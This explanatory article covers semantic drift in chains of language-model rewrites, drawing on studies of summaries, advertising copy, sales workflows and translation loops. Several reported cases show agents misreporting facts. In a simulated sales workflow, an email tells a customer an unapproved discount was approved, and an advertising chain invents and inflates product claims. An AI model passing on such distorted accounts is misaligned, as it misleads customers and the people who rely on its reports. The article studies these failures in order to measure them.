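# Semantic drift in text rewritten by language models

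## What semantic drift is and how a chain of rewrites works

Semantic drift is the difference in meaning between an original text, called the source, and a later version of it. When a language model summarises, translates or polishes a document, it may change the claims as well as the wording. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, including its qualifiers, the words that limit how certain it is or whom it covers. In a rewriting chain, each writer sees only the previous version, and each rewrite, called a hop, can change the meaning further. Researchers often compare such chains to the children's game of telephone, in which a message often changes as players whisper it down a line.

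### One claim through three hops

A hypothetical claim from the report of a small medical trial passes through three models. The first summarises the report, the second turns the summary into a product brief, and the third writes an advertisement from the brief.

| Version | Text | Change since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Source: trial report | "In a 12-week trial with 40 adults who had chronic migraine, the device may have cut headache days by about 1.5 a month compared with a dummy device." | |
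| Hop 1: summary | "In a 12-week trial with 40 adults who had chronic migraine, the device cut headache days by about 1.5 a month." | Dropped: "may have"; the comparison with a dummy device |
| Hop 2: product brief | "In a clinical trial, the device cut migraine attacks by 1.5 a month." | Dropped: the size and length of the trial; "chronic"; "about". Altered: headache days became attacks |
| Hop 3: advertisement | "Clinically proven to reduce migraine attacks every month, starting in the first week." | Dropped: the figure. Strengthened: one trial became proof. Invented: an effect in the first week |

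Each of these rewrites is easy to excuse. The summary is shorter and keeps every number. The product brief replaces the awkward phrase "headache days" with a familiar one, but a migraine attack can last up to three days, so 1.5 fewer headache days may mean less than one fewer attack. By the third hop, the model's input is only an unqualified statement that the device did well in a clinical trial, which is easily reworded as "clinically proven". An editor who checked the advertisement against the brief might remove only the phrase about the first week. If the same editor checked it against the trial report, almost nothing would remain, because the advertisement presents a tentative result for 40 people with one form of migraine as a proven result for anyone with migraine.

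The loss of "may have" in the first rewrite is realistic. The phrase is a hedge, a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain or limited. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), a study of information passed between models through 100 successive rewrites, reports that hedged language had a half-life of one rewrite, while the facts it qualified often survived.

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also describe an experiment that closely resembles the whole chain. They gave a technical product report to a model in the role of an engineer, who interpreted it for an "advertising designer". The designer then drafted copy for a "product manager" to polish. Only the engineer saw the report. They sorted the resulting drift into omission, exaggeration, misrepresentation and fabrication, and 32 of the 61 cases they coded were omissions.

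### Drift from the source and drift since the last hop

At any point in a chain one can compare the current text with the source or with the version one hop earlier, and the answers may have little to do with each other. Huang and colleagues define semantic drift by the comparison with the source. Write m₀ for the source, mₖ for the text after k hops, and D for any suitable measure of the discrepancy in meaning. Drift is then present after k hops when

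D(m₀, mₖ) > 0.

Strictly, their D compares the intended meaning of the source with the last model's interpretation of the last text. The change made by a single hop is D(mₖ₋₁, mₖ). Huang and colleagues say that small, locally reasonable edits often compound into large shifts. This happens in the migraine example because nearly every edit shifts the meaning in the same direction. Edits can also cancel each other out. If the third model had written the legally cautious "may help", it would have departed from its brief but happened to move the text back towards the trial report.

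A hop that changes nothing still passes on any earlier errors. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) tested this by inserting a wrong value partway through chains relayed by a weak model. Three hops later, the error remained in 83 to 100 per cent of the chains, depending on the message format. Comparing each message with the one before it would mostly have found nothing wrong over those hops. The same paper also found that drift is not inevitable, since strong models showed no telephone effect when told to pass the content on faithfully.

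Over a long chain, small changes can add up until the text means something very different from the original. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times, and compared each new English version with the initial one. One news item began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two round trips through Thai, the story was nearly intact, though the car was now worth "up to" £50,000. After ten, a bus had received a $50,000 fine because a large rock came loose from it. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation after a rock struck it, and by the hundredth, the money went to a small car. The number 50,000 remained through all 200 translations, so a check for that number alone would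 have passed every version even though its currency and meaning had changed.

Researchers measure such differences in several ways. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, and specialised models estimate whether this holds. Embedding similarity is a score of how close two texts are in meaning. A program computes it by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. A model judge is a language model that researchers ask to compare or grade texts.

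Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested for entailment in both directions between a source claim and a later text, and counted the two as equivalent if each entailed the other. A rewrite has added something if it entails the claim but the claim doesn't entail it, and has lost something if the reverse is true. They sent short claims through five hops, asking a model at each hop for a "concise verified summary", and compared every version with the original claim. When the same small model did all five rewrites in a chain, 74.7 per cent of the texts were still equivalent to the source after the first hop and 62.7 per cent after the fifth, averaged over five such models. The first hop therefore changed about a quarter of the claims, and the next four together raised that share by only about 12 percentage points.

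In a chain of five different models, by contrast, the equivalent share fell from 93.5 to 31.3 per cent. More than half of that fall came at the fourth hop, where Mistral 7B took over and the share dropped from 79.3 to 41.6 per cent. Cao and Dou did not vary the order of the models, so their result cannot separate the effect of that model from that of its place in the chain. The final figure alone would not show this drop, which is a good reason to record the individual hops as well. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) does so, reporting the average change between consecutive models alongside the final state of the text.

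### Faithful is not the same as true

Faithfulness is agreement with the source, while factuality is agreement with the world. If the migraine trial had a wiring fault and the device does nothing, a word-for-word copy of the trial report would be faithful but false. If the advertisement said that migraine is more common in women than in men, that statement would be true but unfaithful, because nothing in the trial report supports it.

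The distinction goes back to work on news summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. For the best of the four systems tested, 26.9 per cent of the summaries were faithful and another 7.8 per cent were unfaithful but true. One model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 although the article gave no year. Those systems are long obsolete, and most of what they added was wrong. The more lasting result is that 76.9 per cent of the summaries written by the BBC's journalists also contained material that the article did not support. The journalists had written these summaries as the introductory sentences of their stories, and included facts that the rest of the text did not repeat. Maynez and colleagues presumed that these summaries were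 true, and argued that additions from background knowledge are acceptable when they are correct and improve the summary.

That position is reasonable for a newspaper reader but harder to defend in a chain, where the next writer cannot tell which statements came from the source and which from general knowledge. Recent evaluations tend to be stricter. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prompts a model judge to call a sentence faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. Meaning can still drift under this test, because it checks what a sentence asserts, and a text can mislead by what it leaves out. For example, "In a trial, the device may have cut headache days" would pass even though it omits the 40 patients and the 12 weeks mentioned in the source.

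Copying does not guarantee faithfulness either. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) examined summaries made entirely of sentences copied from the source. In such a summary, a sentence that begins with "That" can end up next to a sentence other than the one it referred to, so the reader takes it to be about something else.

Cao and Dou chose claims that Wikipedia evidence neither supported nor contradicted. After five hops through different models, 20.7 per cent of the texts contradicted the claim they started from. All of these count as drift, but Cao and Dou point out that a text that contradicts an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Some of the models may have corrected a mistake, particularly as the prompt asked for a "verified" summary and supplied nothing to verify it with.

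### Another use of the term

"Semantic drift" has a second technical meaning that doesn't involve rewriting. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) used the term for a single long text that starts out correct and becomes incorrect as the model keeps writing. They had Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, write 500 short biographies, then split each into individual facts and checked them against an external source. To score drift, they found the point in each biography that best separated the correct facts from the incorrect ones, then averaged the share of correct facts before it and the share of incorrect facts after it. If 88 per cent of the facts before the point are correct and 78 per cent of those after it are incorrect, the score is 0.83. A biography with errors scattered throughout would score around 0.5. Llama 2 70B's biographies averaged 0.78.

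Apart from the name, this kind of drift has little in common with drift in a chain of rewrites. The score measures factuality by checking the text against the facts of a person's life, and there is no source text to be faithful to. Stopping the model early worked for Spataru and colleagues, but it has no obvious application to a chain of rewrites.

### Where chains occur

One common chain of rewrites is a report built from other reports. In 2025, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, hands some research tasks to a "sub-agent", and that Anthropic's Claude Research tool takes a more sophisticated multi-agent approach. An agent here is a model that carries out a task, often as part of a larger system. If the agent that writes the final answer works only from other agents' reports, the reader is already two rewrites away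 from the original documents. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studies the same situation when agents pass on what they have learned, and compares a summary of the evidence with a summary of a summary.

Online shops turn product facts into copy on a very large scale. Amazon has tools that generate a full listing from a few words, an image or a web link. Amazon says more than 900,000 sellers have used them, and that sellers accept the generated text with little or no editing about 90 per cent of the time. This may be because the text is accurate or because sellers do not check it closely. Another tool, described in Amazon's *Product listings with gen AI*, continuously analyses live listings and suggests new titles and descriptions, which the seller can accept with a click. One model can therefore rewrite a listing that another model wrote. The use of AI for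 listings is not limited to Amazon. Marketplace Pulse's *How Marketplace Sellers Are Using AI* reports that 63.5 per cent of the sellers surveyed for its 2026 index used AI to optimise listings.

The most detailed record of such a chain comes from a simulated office sales workflow that Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) describe in *EAIR*. Agents turn a meeting transcript into a summary, the summary into an entry in the customer database, and eventually all of it into an email to the customer. In one case, a finance manager said in the meeting that they were personally inclined to support an 18 per cent discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A later summary left out that limitation, the database entry recorded the request as reviewed, and the email told the customer that the discount was approved.

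Ma and colleagues ran the workflow 150 times with ten different models. The first summary erased the manager's hedge in 137 of the 146 cases they could assess, or 93.8 per cent. Only 3 summaries misstated whether anybody had approved the discount, so a check for false approvals at that stage would have found almost no problem. By the database entry, the share with a wrong approval status had risen to 28.7 per cent, and Ma and colleagues point to the form, whose status field allowed only four values. In 38 of the 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the discount had been approved or even submitted for approval. The researchers designed the workflow to expose such failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in real offices. Later steps kept the drift from reaching the customer in 60 of the 96 runs where it appeared, 35 of them because of the sales agent's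 decision on whether to send the email.

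## The kinds of drift and how often each occurs

The sales workflow tracked a single discount through a chain. To learn which kinds of drift are common, researchers have to examine every change a chain makes and sort the changes by type. Huang and colleagues did this for advertising copy in a small experiment and counted the changes of each type.

### The advertising experiment

Each run begins with a technical report that gives a product's specifications and test results. The engineer interprets it, the advertising designer drafts the copy and the product manager polishes it. Each agent writes only once, so later agents cannot ask earlier ones questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compares the advertisement with the original report and gives it a drift score, with higher scores for more severe drift. Huang and colleagues ran the chain three times on each of five product reports, for a total of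 15 runs.

Only the product report varies between runs. The researchers never showed the product manager the source, shortened the chain or told the designer to keep warnings, so the experiment cannot identify which feature of the chain causes the drift. They did make such comparisons elsewhere in the paper. In a negotiation between three agents, for example, they changed only the prompt of a fourth agent that summarised each round, and agreement rose quickly once that agent began to propose compromises. A similar comparison here might have used an identical chain that ended in a plain product description. The advertising task would then have accounted for any difference in drift.

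Huang and colleagues do not include the agents' prompts for this experiment or name the model that played the three roles. Which model they used matters because *Faithful, Not Corrective* found that strong models can relay content without drift.

### Four types in one advertisement

The four types describe what happens to a claim between the source and the later text:

- **Omission:** the later text drops a claim or one of its qualifiers.
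- **Exaggeration:** the claim survives but becomes stronger or broader.
- **Misrepresentation:** the claim takes on a different or contrary sense.
- **Fabrication:** a claim appears that has no basis in the source.

Huang and colleagues print the log of one run, for a smartphone called the Stellar X1, along with the judge's findings.

| Feature | Specifications | Final advertisement | Judge's label |
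|---|---|---|---|
| 10x digital zoom | Lossy | "without losing quality" | Fabrication |
| Water resistance | Tested in fresh water; not advised for beach or pool use | "ideal for adventurers and nature enthusiasts", with no warning | Omission |
| Battery | 15 hours of video in a lab test | "Stay Powered Up All Day" | Exaggeration |
| Charging | 25 watts | Ready "in a flash" | Exaggeration |
| Display | 800 nits of brightness | Lets the user "see everything under the sun" | Exaggeration |
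| Processor | Eight cores; no performance benchmarks | "groundbreaking"; switches tasks "without a hitch" | Exaggeration |

The log also shows where each change happened. The engineer passed on a version of the warning about water, and the designer left it out. Huang and colleagues fault the product manager, the last agent, for reinforcing the errors instead of correcting them, but an agent without access to the source can correct only what looks wrong in the text it receives. The zoom claim may be such a case, since digital zoom generally reduces image quality somewhat. However, the designer's copy contained no sign that the phone was unsuitable for swimming pools.

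The false claim about zoom developed in stages. According to the specifications, the 10x zoom is lossy. The engineer wrote of "potential degradation in clarity", which turns a certainty into a possibility. The designer then invited buyers to zoom "without fear of losing quality", and the product manager shortened this to "without losing quality". Huang and colleagues say that no drift occurred at the engineer's stage, but a stricter reader would disagree. The engineer also changed "not advised" for beach or pool use to "not guaranteed", and described pools as saline, which most are not. These changes are slight, but they affect the two features that the advertisement later misrepresented most seriously.

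GPT-5 called the zoom claim a fabrication because the chain had invented a capability. By the definitions above, misrepresentation fits better, because the specifications include a claim about the quality of the 10x zoom and the advertisement contradicts it. The judge did not label any of the examples printed by Huang and colleagues as misrepresentation, so the zoom claim is the closest example in the log. The screen's refresh rate is a clearer candidate for fabrication. The final advertisement puts it at 120 Hz, but the specifications printed in the log give no refresh rate. The judge did not mention the refresh rate in its findings.

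Some statements fit more than one type of drift. The advertisement omits the warning about pools and beaches, but it also says that dust and water "don't stand a chance" against the phone, which exaggerates a rating for temporary submersion. The judge recorded an omission, but another judge could reasonably have recorded an exaggeration, or both.

### One score for type and severity

On the judge's scale, mild exaggeration scores 2 to 3 and fabrication 9 to 10, so a single score reflects both the kind of drift and its severity. This order makes some sense because most people expect an advertisement to call a processor groundbreaking and discount the word, but they have no such reason to discount an invented feature.

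The scale can misrank an error when its type doesn't match its seriousness. If an advertisement invented a detail about the box the phone came in, the scale would rank that fabrication near the top, although no buyer would be much worse off. The missing advice about pools isn't a fabrication, but it could lead a buyer to ruin the phone. Huang and colleagues use a similar ten-point scale in another experiment, where GPT-5 scores how far several agents duplicated each other's work. That scale runs from distinct tasks to nearly identical ones, so each step up means more duplication. The drift scale has to treat fabrication as a larger amount of exaggeration, although it is a different kind of error.

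Average scores can hide differences between texts. Two advertisements that each score 6 have the same mean as a pair that scores 2 and 10, but in the second pair, one text may be harmless and the other unfit to publish.

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, describe a pilot study in which annotators rated whole news summaries on a single scale. The annotators agreed less than when they judged individual sentences, and their ratings did not show where the errors were. In the main study, annotators judged whether each sentence was factual and named the type of any error. The researchers argue that errors differ in importance and that unfaithfulness has several dimensions, which a single label cannot capture.

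A yes-or-no check doesn't show how much a sentence has changed. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) criticizes the automatic checker FactCC for failing to distinguish a mildly paraphrased sentence from a completely fabricated one. FactCC only classifies each sentence of a summary as entailed by the source or not. It is probably better to record, for every changed claim, the type of change and the likely consequence for someone who relies on the new version. An editor could then sort the changes by either.

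### What 61 cases can support

Across the experiment, Huang and colleagues coded 61 occurrences of drift.

| Type | Cases | Share of all cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 32 | 52% | 39–65% |
| Exaggeration | 24 | 39% | 27–53% |
| Misrepresentation | 3 | 5% | 1–14% |
| Fabrication | 2 | 3% | 0.4–11% |

The intervals are calculated from the counts using the standard exact method for proportions. They show the plausible range for each true share if the 61 cases were a random sample. Fabrication, for example, could account for anywhere from one case in 250 to one in nine. These ranges are too narrow because the cases come from only 15 runs, three on each of five reports. Some reports may lead to the same error in all three runs, and those repeats provide less information than three separate errors would.

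Omission and exaggeration together account for 56 of the 61 cases of drift in this chain. The 32 to 24 split between them doesn't establish which is more common, because a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time even if they were equally common.

These figures are shares of the coded errors, not of the texts. The two fabrications are 3 per cent of the 61 errors, but if they occurred in different advertisements, they affected 2 of the 15, or 13 per cent. The 32 omissions could be spread over all the advertisements or concentrated in a few. Calculating the risk to any single claim would also require knowing how many claims the five reports contained.

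The count of omissions also depends on which ones the coder thinks are worth counting. An advertisement has to leave out most of a technical report, so not every missing detail is an error. For the Stellar X1, the judge listed one omission. A stricter coder could have added another, because the advertisement didn't mention that the 15 hours of video came from a lab test. Added claims are easier to count because they all appear in the rewritten text.

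There are so few misrepresentations and fabrications that relabeling a single claim can change the counts substantially. If the Stellar X1 run is among those coded, relabeling the zoom claim as a misrepresentation would cut the fabrications from two to one, and counting the refresh rate as a fabrication would bring them back to two. GPT-5 was the only judge, and the reliability of such judges is a separate question.

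How often each kind of drift occurs also depends on the task. Advertising copy is full of superlatives, so a chain that summarised medical records would probably produce fewer exaggerations. Other tasks may produce far more misrepresentation. In Cao and Dou's chains of five different models, about a fifth of the final texts contradicted the claim they started from. That figure is a share of texts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 5 per cent here, but it shows that changes to a contrary sense are not rare in every task.

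### How the four types fit older schemes

Researchers were classifying unfaithful statements, usually calling them hallucinations, long before they studied chains of rewrites. Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations in news summaries into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that a reader could not infer from it. In one of their examples, systems summarized an article about the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system made an intrinsic error by describing Sadiq Khan, whom the article mentions as a likely rival, as a former mayor. Another made an extrinsic error by giving the candidate, Zac Goldsmith, the first name Nigel, which appears nowhere in the article.

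Pagnoni and colleagues divided errors more finely, into seven types. Three concern the parts of a single statement: the relation it asserts, the people or things involved, and circumstances such as time and place. Two concern links between statements, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person or a false order of events. The other two are information from outside the article and grammar so bad that a sentence loses its meaning. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) uses the dataset built on this scheme to test how well language models detect unfaithful sentences.

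A more recent scheme, from *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), covers many kinds of writing task. It lists 11 types of hallucination, seven concerning faithfulness and four factuality. Three of the faithfulness types correspond to types of drift: contradiction with the input, baseless information and information omission.

The schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Type of drift | Maynez and colleagues | Pagnoni and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
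|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No category | No category, unless the loss makes a remaining sentence wrong | Information omission, if the task calls for a complete account |
| Exaggeration | No category of its own | No category of its own; a change in certainty can count as a circumstance error | No category of its own |
| Misrepresentation | Intrinsic | Errors of relation, entity, circumstance, reference or link | Contradiction with the input |
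| Fabrication | Extrinsic | Out-of-article error | Baseless information |

Exaggeration fits these schemes badly because they mostly classify statements by whether the source supports them and, if not, where the wrong material came from. An exaggerated claim has a basis in the source but overstates it. An annotator could call "Stay Powered Up All Day" an intrinsic error, because it distorts the 15-hour figure, or an extrinsic one, because the specifications don't describe a day of ordinary use. A lenient annotator might accept it as a loose paraphrase and record no error.

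Pagnoni and colleagues come closest to having a category for exaggeration. Their circumstance errors include errors in modality, which is whether a statement presents something as certain, possible or necessary. An annotator could therefore mark a circumstance error if a summary turned "may reduce" into "reduces". But the category also includes wrong dates and places, so its total does not show how often claims became more certain. The category would also miss exaggerations that don't change the certainty, such as extending a result from one group of patients to everyone.

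The two older schemes leave out omission because their annotators looked for errors in the text of the summary, where a missing claim leaves nothing to mark. Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark the words in a summary that the article did not support, and Pagnoni and colleagues had them judge a summary sentence by sentence. Pagnoni and colleagues called their typology complete because only about 1 per cent of the errors fell outside its seven types, but it is complete only for errors visible in the summary.

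Later authors disagree about how to classify omission. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, says intrinsic hallucination can include omitting crucial details. Xu and colleagues give omission its own category but apply it only to tasks that demand a complete and accurate account of the input. They hold that a paraphrase must not add, omit or alter any detail, whereas a summary needs to keep only the core meaning. Losing the warning about pools would therefore be an error in a paraphrase, but in a summary it would be an error only if the warning were judged part of the core meaning. It is unclear how this rule applies to the task that Huang and colleagues studied, because an advertisement based on a specification sheet is neither a paraphrase nor quite a summary.

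### Why fabrication looks common in some studies and rare in others

The older studies found a very different distribution from the advertising experiment, in which fabrication was the least common type. Across the four systems that Maynez and colleagues tested, 63.3 to 71.5 per cent of summaries contained an extrinsic hallucination, meaning added material, and only 16.9 to 19.9 per cent contained an intrinsic one.

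Part of the difference comes from how the studies count. Maynez and colleagues report the share of texts with at least one hallucination and leave out omissions. Without omissions, the advertising counts come to 29 cases, of which 24 are exaggerations. If an annotator counted all 24 as unsupported additions, 26 of the 29 cases would be extrinsic and the two studies would look much more alike. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much lacking a category for exaggeration can change the result.

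Maynez and colleagues tested models trained on the introductory sentences that BBC journalists wrote for their own articles. These sentences so often went beyond the rest of the article that training rewarded the models for adding information. Pagnoni and colleagues found a similar effect of the data when they collected judgements on 2,250 summaries from nine systems. On the BBC articles, 92 per cent of the summaries contained an error, most often information from outside the article or a wrong entity. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where the summaries stayed closer to the original wording, 43 per cent contained an error, most often a wrong entity or an unclear reference. All of these systems are obsolete, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The difference in the most common errors between the two sets of articles is more useful, because it suggests that no single ranking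 of error types will hold for every task.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert the errors and chose how many examples of each type to include, so their counts don't show how often each type occurs naturally.

Even with an agreed scheme, people find it harder to name the type of an error than to notice one. Pagnoni and colleagues measured agreement between three annotators using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.58 for whether a sentence was factual, but only 0.39 for the type of error in sentences that all three considered wrong. Trained annotators disagreed this much over news summaries, so a difference of one or two cases between misrepresentation and fabrication in advertising copy means very little.

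### Frequency and harm

A rare type of drift can do far more harm than a common one. Huang and colleagues mention safety and compliance violations among the possible results of drift, but they count every case equally. In the Stellar X1 advertisement, they count the word "groundbreaking" and the missing advice about pools as one case each.

The risk from each type of drift is how often it occurs multiplied by how much harm it does, and the counts measure only frequency. If, for illustration, one in ten of the 32 omissions removed a safety warning or an equally important condition, there would be about three such cases, more than all the fabrications in the sample. Even a small share of dangerous omissions could therefore do more harm than all the fabrications combined.

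Fabrications can also be dangerous. An invented dose in a medical leaflet could hurt someone, and so could a false claim that a phone is safe to use in the bath. But omissions can be harder to notice. A reader who doubts a stated claim can look it up, while a buyer who has never seen the advice about pools has no reason to look for it. An editor who checks each sentence of the advertisement against the specifications may also miss the omission. To find it, the editor would have to start from the specifications and look for each condition in the advertisement.

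The harm from an omission also depends on how the next writer handles the missing information. In the sales workflow, once a summary had left out that the discount lacked approval, a later agent could describe it as approved without contradicting anything in the text it received. A count based on the final email would include this as a misrepresentation, although the first error in the chain was an omission.

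## The view that every rewrite adds error

One explanation of semantic drift treats a chain of rewrites as a noisy channel, the term in information theory for anything that carries a message and may garble it on the way, such as a crackling phone line. Each rewrite loses some of the source, and a writer who sees only the previous version cannot restore what it left out, so the losses grow with the length of the chain.

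Mohamed and colleagues hold this view of translation chains, calling degradation "inevitable". *ConCise* (2026), which describes a method for answering questions over several rounds of searching, similarly argues that if a model rewrites its whole summary whenever new documents arrive, facts from the early rounds decay as the chain gets longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the idea to teams of agents, arguing that a message from one agent to another can hold no more information about the correct answer than the material it is based on.

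Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, illustrate the problem with four agents that turn company filings into a financial report. In their example, the researcher agent gives a cost as $71.2 billion instead of the $63.1 billion in the filing. The analyst calculates an 8.3 per cent increase from the wrong figure, and the writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer has no access to the filing and approves the analysis. When Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output, 60.7 per cent of them reached the final reports.

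### The data processing inequality

The data processing inequality is the precise form of the claim that later writers cannot recover lost information. M₀ is the source, which could be any of a range of texts, and Mₖ is the version after k hops. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₖ) measures how much a reader's uncertainty about the source falls, on average, after reading Mₖ. It is zero if the two texts are unrelated, and it is never negative.

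The derivation needs one condition, that each version depends only on the one before it. Anyone who has already read Mₖ₋₁ then learns nothing more about the source from Mₖ:

I(M₀; Mₖ | Mₖ₋₁) = 0.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) define rewriting chains as Markovian in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. A chain is Markovian when the model receives only a fixed instruction and the previous text at each step.

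Now consider how much Mₖ₋₁ and Mₖ reveal about the source together. The chain rule of information theory gives the same total whichever text the reader takes first:

I(M₀; Mₖ₋₁, Mₖ) = I(M₀; Mₖ₋₁) + I(M₀; Mₖ | Mₖ₋₁)

I(M₀; Mₖ₋₁, Mₖ) = I(M₀; Mₖ) + I(M₀; Mₖ₋₁ | Mₖ)

The condition makes the final term of the upper line zero, and the final term of the lower line cannot be negative. Therefore

I(M₀; Mₖ) ≤ I(M₀; Mₖ₋₁).

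Because this is true at every hop, information about the source can only stay level or fall along the chain.

For example, suppose that half of the trial reports given to a summariser say a device "may have cut" headache days, the other half say it "cut" them, and the summariser always writes "cut". A later model could add "may" to every summary, which would restore the right wording for half of the reports and wrongly weaken the other half. Readers still could not tell from a summary which wording the original report used.

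### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality permits zero loss. A word-for-word copy keeps all the information, and so does any rewrite from which a reader could work out the source. Some real chains come close to zero loss. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense and then merging it. After ten of these round trips, 17 of the models returned Python code essentially intact. Most other kinds of document fared much worse, and even the best three models lost about a quarter of the content on average.

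The loss can also depend on the writing task. In *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, Fernandez (2026) passed political statements with known truth ratings through a chain of agents and measured at each step how far apart the texts for different ratings were in an embedding space. Writing a neutral report left the separation almost unchanged, at 0.148, but writing a critical assessment of that report reduced it by 10.3 per cent.

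The inequality also does not predict the kind or direction of the errors. A model that swapped "increased" and "decreased" throughout a text would lose no information, because anyone who knew the rule could reconstruct the source perfectly, but it would misrepresent every such claim. The noisy channel also does not explain why exaggeration is so common in the advertising chain, or why hedges disappear before the facts they qualify.

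A later rewrite can sometimes restore a claim that an earlier one dropped, using only information still in the text. For example, if a summary omits the total of 40 patients but still gives 20 in each of two groups, a later writer can add the two numbers to recover the total.

Finally, a text with less information may be more useful to the next model. Tran and Kiela's result assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of its whole input, and they acknowledge that real models often don't, especially when the input is long or noisy. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, treat the loss at each handoff as something to measure and weigh against the loss from a growing context. They had a model reconcile ledgers, either as a single agent or as a series of agents that each did five steps and left a summary for the next. The series did better on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 steps.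 The experiment used one model and one task, and it measured whether the results were correct, not whether the summaries were faithful.

### A model with equal risk at every hop

Predicting how much a chain of rewrites loses requires an assumption about how much each rewrite loses. In the simplest model, every rewrite keeps a claim intact with the same probability p, so the share of claims that survive k rewrites is pᵏ. If p is 0.95, about 60 per cent of claims survive ten rewrites.

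| Chance that one hop keeps a claim intact | Survive 5 hops | Survive 10 hops | Survive 20 hops | Survive 50 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

A whole document is more likely to pick up an error than a single claim is. If a report contains 20 claims and each has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the first rewrite, there is only a 36 per cent chance that all 20 survive it.

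The model assumes that the risk is equal at every hop, that survival at one hop is independent of the others, and that lost claims never return. The assumption of equal risk fits the available data poorly. If the risk in Cao and Dou's single-model chains had stayed as high as it was at the first hop, only 23 per cent of the texts would have been equivalent to the source after five hops, instead of the measured 62.7 per cent.

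The results from Laban and colleagues show the same pattern. Their score measures how similar the returned document is to the original, which isn't strictly the share of claims that survive, but the model's formula can still be applied to it.

| Model | Score after one round trip | Predicted score after ten | Measured score after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
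| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 0.04 | 14.7 |

In each case, the first round trip did more damage than the average later one. Newer models have replaced all four, so the comparison is more useful for the shape of the decline than for its size.

The assumption of independence can also fail badly. In another version of their experiment, Singh and Pawar put an automatic check of the figures after each of the first three agents. The checks missed 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 per cent of the planted errors. Multiplying these rates predicts that 10.6 per cent of errors would escape all three checks, but 23.1 per cent did, because the later checks caught almost nothing that the first had missed. The misses probably had common causes, such as numbers in a format that the checker could not match. This experiment measured errors escaping checks, not claims surviving rewrites, but multiplying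 survival rates would likewise underestimate how many claims survive if some were much more fragile than others.

### Translation chains

The story of the lorry driver's fine comes from the translation experiments of Mohamed and colleagues. They took 150 documents of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. Each of the 100 iterations went through one or more other languages, called bridge languages, before returning to English. There were three set-ups:

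- **One model, one bridge language.** Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B did all the translation, through French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese or Thai.
- **Two models, one bridge language.** For each translation of a news text, the program chose Llama or Mistral at random. The bridge was French or Thai.
- **Several models and languages.** The basic version used Llama and Mistral with both French and Thai in every iteration. One variant added a third model, Gemma 2 9B, and another added Chinese and German.

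Five standard measures compared the wording of each English version with the original. A sixth, FActScore, splits a text into small factual statements and checks each against a reference. Here, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the statements against the original document, so the score measured faithfulness to the original rather than factual accuracy. FActScore checks only the statements in the new version, so a claim can disappear without lowering the score.

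For the news articles and a single model, the average change in FActScore per iteration was as follows.

| Bridge language | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These figures are good for ranking the languages but not for predicting the loss over a whole chain. FActScore runs from 0 to 1, so it could not fall by 0.038 in each of 100 iterations.

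Thai was the most damaging bridge language for both models in all three collections, and the three western European languages were the least damaging. Mohamed and colleagues had expected languages similar to English to preserve more, but they suggest that the cause is how much of each language was in the models' training data. The Vietnamese results offer some support. In all three collections, Vietnamese did less damage than Chinese when Llama translated and more when Mistral did. Similarity to English does not depend on the model, so it cannot explain this reversal by itself, but the differences are small compared with the standard errors. In noisy-channel terms, the amount of noise depends on the combination of model and language.

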